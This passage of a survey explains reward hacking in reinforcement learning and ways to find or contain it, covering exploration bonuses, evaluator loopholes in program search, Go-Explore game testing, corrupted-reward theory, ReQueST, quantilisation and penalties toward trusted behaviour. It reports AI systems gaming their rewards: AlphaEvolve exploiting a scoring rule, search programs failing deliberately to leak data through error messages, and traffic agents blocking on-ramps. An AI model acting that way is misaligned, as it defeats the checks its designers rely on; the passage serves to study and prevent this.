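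The comparison was unequal because a memory conflict on the shared computers stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000. The agent without a bonus had solved only 78 at step 850, so the shorter training could explain the whole difference. The experiment also covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and does not measure exploits, but it does show that ordinary training can widen the range of problems an agent can solve. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the bonus had little to add because the untrained model already tried about 40 different search sequences per question.

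A bonus that adds little exploration should also uncover few extra exploits. But this agent had to match a known answer exactly, which left few ways to cheat, so the result may not hold with weaker verifiers.

In the second experiment, exploration helped an agent stop gaming its reward. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite search queries so that a search engine would return better results. Earlier systems often learned to copy the original query, which already scored well. Most rewrites scored lower, so training did little to encourage further attempts.

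The original instructions told the model to keep the query if it could not improve it. The researchers first changed them to encourage the model to try alternatives. The share of queries the model changed rose from 51 to 95 per cent, and the search score rose from 0.671 to 0.694. A small penalty for exact copies then raised the share to 99.8 per cent but lowered the score to 0.692.

Neither step was a novelty bonus. The penalty targeted one behaviour that the researchers already knew about, and the new instructions produced most of the effect. Exploration helped here because the better rewrites earned more reward than copying did. In the faulty side room, where the exploit earns more than anything else, the agent would have no reason to leave even if it searched more widely.

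### Program search with an archive

Language models can also search without any training, in a way that resembles Go-Explore. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that keeps a population of programs, which serves the same role as Go-Explore's archive. A language model proposes changes to the programs, an evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the better ones become the basis for further changes.

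These systems find loopholes in their evaluators. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve exploited a scoring rule that counted a missing reply as a success, and that such surprises were common. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) tells users to build an "unhackable evaluator" by hand and handle unusual cases carefully, because language models exploit gaps.

As in Go-Explore, a loophole that raises the score can spread, because later programs build on high-scoring ones. If the language model's weights stay fixed, the exploit exists only in programs that a person can read and delete. ThetaEvolve can also train the model during the search, so the exploit could enter the weights, where deleting programs would not remove it.

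Loopholes can also give the model extra information without raising its score. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) audited 90 runs of program search. In two runs, programs were written to fail so that the error message would carry extra information back to the model. One program tested about 150 rules for packing items on data it had generated and returned the rankings in its error message. Error messages also revealed the evaluator's location on the computer 120 times, but no program used it, and none obtained the hidden test data.

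## Finding flaws without training the agent to exploit them

In program search, a person can delete an exploit before any model learns from it, and other systems can also separate search from training. This separation lets a designer find a flaw without reinforcing the behaviour that reached it. Someone still has to notice the flaw, because a search may visit hundreds of thousands of states and the visits alone do not show which are faulty.

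### Exploration as software testing

Large video games often go on sale with faults such as floors that players fall through, because testers cannot cover all of a map that keeps changing during development. *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* (Lu, Georgescu and Verwey, 2022) adapts the first phase of Go-Explore to this testing. The program stores a position whenever it lies more than a metre from every position already stored. Sixteen agents take random actions and restart every 128 steps from a stored position. The program favours restart positions with few visits, positions near places that no agent has reached, or a mixture of the two. It omits Go-Explore's second phase, so it produces a map of reachable positions but no trained policy.

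To find faults, Lu and colleagues compared this map with the game's navigation mesh, a set of polygons that marks where the game's own characters can walk. An agent that reaches a point more than 3 metres from the mesh has probably left the intended routes, and a developer should check how it got there. A part of the mesh that no agent reaches may be blocked by accident.

They tested the method on levels built in Unreal Engine 5, a widely used game engine. The smallest was about 100 metres square and contained two planted bugs. One let the character climb onto the boundary wall and fall off the map, and the other let it walk into a solid block. The search consistently found both in runs of about half an hour. The largest level was 1.5 kilometres square, and the search covered it in 10 hours on one machine. It stored about 200,000 positions and found places where a character could escape from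 the intended area.

An agent trained with random network distillation (RND) made little progress on the larger levels. When Lu and colleagues gave it the same restarts as Go-Explore, it was faster than random actions at first but later fell behind them. Other testers, including a group at Electronic Arts, had already trained agents with curiosity bonuses to test games. Lu and colleagues consider such agents prone to forgetting what they have learned. In their own tests, restarting from stored positions mattered more than training the agent to seek novelty.

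On the largest level, restarting the search near unreached parts of the mesh covered the mesh fastest but found far fewer distinct positions than restarting from rarely visited positions. Because the mesh marks where players are supposed to go, a search guided by it is less likely to find other places they can reach.

This method looks for environment bugs. The mesh contains no information about rewards, so a similar comparison would miss the lagoon in CoastRunners, where the boat stays on the water. A designer could extend the method by recording the extrinsic reward at every stored position and inspecting the highest rewards first. The maze's faulty side room, which gives 1,000 points per step, would top that list before any agent had trained on it. A flaw that gives about as much reward as the intended task would be much harder to spot.

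In *Reward Augmentation in Reinforcement Learning for Testing Distributed Systems*, Borgarelli, Enea and colleagues (2024) trained an agent but rewarded it only for novelty. A distributed system is a group of machines that must keep their data consistent when some crash or messages arrive late. The agent decides which messages arrive next and which machines fail or recover. A reward for finding bugs would be too rare to learn from, so the agent receives a bonus of 1/k the kth time it takes a given action in a given state.

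The method also replaces the usual sum of rewards with a maximum, so an action's value is the largest discounted bonus it can lead to. Suppose one path leads through three states with a bonus of 0.5 each, and another leads through two familiar states, with a bonus of 0.01 each, to a completely new state with a bonus of 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the sum is 1.43 for the first path and 0.92 for the second, so an agent using the sum would take the first. The maximum is 0.50 for the first path and 0.90 for the second, so an agent using the maximum heads for the new state. Borgarelli and colleagues acknowledge that this rule could prevent an agent from learning the best policy for an ordinary reward, but a tester only needs to reach new states.

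The agent also received hints called waypoints, which are conditions such as "a leader has been elected". These successfully steered the search in 20 of 26 cases. Using novelty and waypoints together, the method found 13 bugs, five of them previously unknown, in three systems. It found them more often than competing methods.

Nobody needs to deploy the testing agent, so it does no harm if it learns strange behaviour. The harder problem is recognising a fault. A distributed system has correctness rules that a program can check, such as a requirement that the machines agree on the data. There is usually no such rule for reward flaws. If a designer could write a program that recognised every unwanted behaviour, they could include it in the reward function and there would be no flaw.

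### Filters that share the verifier's mistakes

A filter between the explorer and the final policy must also be able to recognise faults. The filter in the explorer-and-student method of *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* lacks this ability because it checks correctness with the same kind of verifier that rewarded the explorer.

A filter like this can raise the share of exploits. Suppose an explorer produces 1,000 answers, of which 600 are honest and correct, 20 are exploits that fool the verifier, and 380 are wrong answers that the verifier rejects. The filter keeps the 600 honest answers and the 20 exploits, so the share of exploits rises from 2 to 3.2 per cent. A separate check that catches 90 per cent of the exploits and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the honest answers would leave 2 exploits among 572 answers, or about 0.35 per cent.

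Adding more checks helps only if they miss different exploits. Two checks that each miss 10 per cent of exploits together miss 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent if both miss the same ones. The method can train several explorers in parallel and pool their answers. This increases the variety of solutions, but also the chance that at least one explorer finds an exploit the shared filter misses. If each explorer independently had a 5 per cent chance of finding a particular exploit of this kind, three would have a 14 per cent chance of finding it at least once.

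Go-Explore's treasure-room filter used information independent of the score, but writing it required having already seen the bug. Catching an unknown exploit takes more general information about what the designer wants.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out when such information is enough. They distinguished the true reward, which reflects what the designer wants, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. A state is corrupt if the two differ. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other evidence that could reveal an inflated reward.

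If the observed reward can be wrong in any way, no agent can reliably do well. When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, every possible world has a mirror world, in which a true reward of 0.9 becomes 0.1 and the errors change so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and the more true reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other.

The problem becomes solvable if the agent can learn about a state's reward from other states. Suppose at most q states give false information. The agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, because most of those must be right. If three states are corrupt, observations from seven are enough. A person who reviews a recording in the laboratory could provide a safe observation. A second verifier that misses the same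 errors as the first would add nothing. Everitt and colleagues developed this result for faulty sensors and note that systematic errors in human judgement probably need different assumptions.

### Asking people about imagined behaviour

People can also judge a situation before any agent reaches it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues developed a method for this, called ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). ReQueST first trains a model of how the environment responds to actions. It uses this model to generate imagined trajectories, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model made up of several neural networks learns to predict these labels. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied, and an agent acts on the learned reward only after that.

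ReQueST chooses each imagined trajectory τ by maximising

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the learned model of the environment, and λ determines how realistic it has to be. The method uses four versions of J. They favour trajectories on which the reward networks disagree, trajectories with high predicted reward, trajectories with low predicted reward, and trajectories unlike those the user has already labelled. The version that favours high predicted reward is a direct search for reward flaws, because it shows the user the behaviour that an agent would learn to prefer.

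In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map and avoid a trap near the upper right corner. It started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner during the final test. Two comparison methods gathered feedback only on states that an agent had visited in training. They never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time in the test. ReQueST's reward model correctly identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

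In the test, the first demonstrations led the reward model to predict that going up and to the right was good, even beyond the goal. ReQueST therefore showed the user imagined positions in the far corner, and the user labelled them neutral. These labels corrected the reward model before any agent could act on the mistake.

Novelty was not the most useful reason to ask a question. On handwritten digits, questions about novel pictures helped at first but later became repetitive and slowed learning. In a car-racing game, the novel cases mostly showed the car standing still, because the earlier data showed it moving. Leaving out questions about uncertain cases did more harm than leaving out questions about novel ones in the digit and map tests. In the racing game, leaving out questions about cases with low predicted reward did the most harm.

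The map test also made it easy to generate unvisited states. The researchers wrote the model of movement by hand and let the program query any position, so it could generate states in the trap without having been there. A model learned from experience might be unable to generate the maze's side room if no recorded trajectory came near it. All the users were simulated and designed to label states correctly. When the agent started in the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods.

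*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. In another version, the distance between two blocks determined the agent's reward, so it had to avoid touching them, which would be a form of reward tampering. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring safely, and labelling imagined trajectories took another 10 hours. In the arena with an edge, the method produced a capable agent with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning. Most of the remaining unsafe events were contractors' mistakes. The agent collected two of the three apples on average.

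Human feedback introduced its own reward flaw. The contractors gave higher rewards for being closer to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand next to one without eating it. Rahtz and colleagues noticed this and added a 100-point bonus whenever a high predicted reward suddenly dropped, as it would when an apple disappeared. An agent might also trigger the bonus by turning quickly away from an apple. People who can judge a short clip may still not foresee how an agent will maximise their ratings.

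### Choosing at random among good states

Another approach, quantilisation, makes the agent less likely to settle on the flaws that remain. An ordinary agent looks for the highest reward, and inflated rewards are likely to be among the highest. A quantilising agent instead picks at random from a set of good options. In the simplest version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

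Their guarantee assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent can reach and stay in any state, and that at most q of the |S| states are corrupt. It also assumes that high rewards are common, so that at least half the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on. At least (1 − δ)|S| states then qualify. In the worst case, q of these have a true reward of zero and the others have exactly δ. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least

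$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)\,|S|}\right)$$

A higher threshold raises the reward in the good states but leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|). Regret is how much less true reward the agent gets than the best possible policy, and with this threshold its long-run average per step is at most

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{q}{|S|}}\right)^2$$

If 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06. In an environment with 1,000 states, one of them corrupt, the threshold would be about 0.97 and at least 32 states would meet it. The agent would lose about 3 per cent by accepting slightly lower rewards and another 3 per cent from the chance of picking the corrupt state. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can have a regret close to 1. The bound rises to 0.19 if 1 per cent of states are corrupt and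 to 0.53 if 10 per cent are.

Randomness helps when the flaws are where a maximising agent would go and there are many good alternatives. If flaws were scattered at random, a maximiser would be no more likely to land on one than a quantiliser. Everitt and colleagues compare this with the sorting algorithm Quicksort, which is fast on random lists but slow on a few particular ones. Shuffling the list first protects against someone who chooses a list to slow the algorithm down, but it doesn't help if the list was already random.

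The agent also has to randomise over states rather than actions. If one action leads to a good state and 99 others lead to a corrupt one, an agent that sometimes picks random actions will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. A quantiliser chooses randomly between the two states, so it has an even chance of picking the good one.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid with one corrupt tile and one, two or four good tiles. The corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and each good tile was worth 0.9. An ordinary Q-learning agent, which took its top-rated action 90 per cent of the time, averaged a true reward of 0.03 or less. A quantiliser with δ at 0.2 averaged 0.38 with one good tile, 0.59 with two and 0.74 with four. The results varied widely between runs because an agent that picked the corrupt tile stayed there. With one good tile, raising δ to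 0.8 reduced the average to 0.05, although a good tile worth 0.9 should still have qualified.

This simple rule would fail with the faulty side room. If scaling turns the room's 1,000 points into a reward of 1, a normal reward of 1 point becomes 0.001, and the room is the only state above any reasonable threshold. Ranking the states and choosing from the top 3 per cent would avoid this, because a state with a huge reward would then count no more than any other state in the top group.

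Quantilisation also needs more exploration than ordinary training, since the agent has to visit every state before choosing. Directed exploration could speed this up, and a visit to a flaw would do little harm because no update would reinforce it. But visiting every state is impossible in a large environment. Everitt and colleagues describe a more general version that chooses among policies, but call it unsuitable for practical use because it has to evaluate every possible policy first.

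### Penalising novelty

A designer can also reverse the sign of the novelty bonus, so that the agent avoids unfamiliar situations. This idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. The agent can greatly overestimate the value of actions missing from the records, and it cannot try those actions to correct its estimates. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi et al., 2021) proposed subtracting a novelty bonus to discourage such actions.

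Subtracting it from the recorded rewards would achieve almost nothing, because every recorded action is familiar and has a bonus near zero. Rezaeifar and colleagues subtract it from the estimated value of the next action instead. The training target for a recorded step becomes

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a') - b(s',a')\big)$$

where Q(s′, a′) is the estimated return from action a′ in the next state s′, and b is the novelty bonus. Suppose a recorded action has an estimated value of 5 and a bonus of 0, while an unrecorded one has an estimated value of 9 and a bonus of 6. The second is now worth only 3, so the agent prefers the first.

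RND worked badly as a penalty in these experiments, and the researchers used another measure of novelty. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) found that RND could recognise unfamiliar actions well enough, but the policy could not learn to reduce the penalty. Changing how RND's fixed network combined the state and the action solved this, and the resulting agent performed about as well as one that needed up to 50 value networks. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) uses one variant of RND both as a bonus when an agent should explore and as a penalty when it should not.

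A novelty penalty keeps an agent away from reward flaws that are absent from the records, but it does little about flaws the records contain. If the records include many visits to the side room, the room is familiar and its 1,000 points count in full. The penalty also discourages good surprises as much as bad ones. If the unrecorded action in the example really was worth 9, the agent gives up 4 points and never learns the action's true value.

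### Staying near trusted behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) applies a similar idea to agents that can still interact with their environment. It starts from a base policy that the designer trusts, such as a model of ordinary human driving. Designers usually choose a reward that makes sense for normal behaviour, so the reward tends to agree with the true objective in states the base policy visits, but it can differ from it in other states. In a traffic simulator, agents rewarded for average speed learned to block motorway on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

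The remedy is to maximise the flawed reward minus a penalty for visiting different states and taking different actions from the base policy:

$$J(\pi,\tilde{R}) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}$$

The first term is the policy's return under the flawed reward. The distributions μ give how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, and χ² measures the difference between them. It is especially sensitive to things the base policy rarely does. If a policy spends 10 per cent of its time in a room where the base policy spends 1 per cent, χ² is about 0.8. If the base policy spends only 0.1 per cent there, χ² is about 9.8, and if it never enters the room, χ² is infinite.

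Language-model training often uses a related penalty that compares the two policies' actions but not the states they reach. This can fail in longer tasks because small differences in action add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than usual at each step led to dangerous glucose levels.

The table shows median true rewards in three of the simulations, where higher is better. The penalty column gives the best result among the versions that compare visited states.

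| Task | Base policy | Flawed reward alone | Flawed reward with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all three tasks. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the agent also improved about 85 per cent as much as an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, it improved only 21 per cent as much, probably because much better policies lie far from the base policy. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the true reward, which a designer normally cannot measure.

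The method guarantees a minimum true reward, but only for policies that do nothing the base policy would never do. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) explains why such a limit is hard to avoid. Even if the two rewards agree in familiar states, the true reward could be arbitrarily bad elsewhere.

Within the familiar states, Liu and colleagues train the agent for the worst true reward that still has a given correlation r with the flawed one. This makes the agent more cautious when the correlation is weak. With rewards on a standard scale, their penalty has a relative strength of √(1 − r²)/r, compared with √(1 − r²) in the earlier method. The two strengths are similar at r = 0.9 (0.48 and 0.44) but not at r = 0.3 (3.18 and 0.95). The new method did better in the worst case in all five environments tested.

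In the maze, if the base policy never enters the side room, the penalty for even one visit is infinite in theory. In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the penalty with a neural network, so it is finite, and a reward of 1,000 points per step might outweigh it.

Staying near trusted behaviour also leaves the flaw in the reward function, where it could affect a later agent with a weaker penalty or a different base policy. A designer could first run a search that trains no policy, inspect the states with the highest rewards and repair any flaws. Training with a penalty afterwards would give some protection against flaws the search missed. None of the studies above tested this combination.
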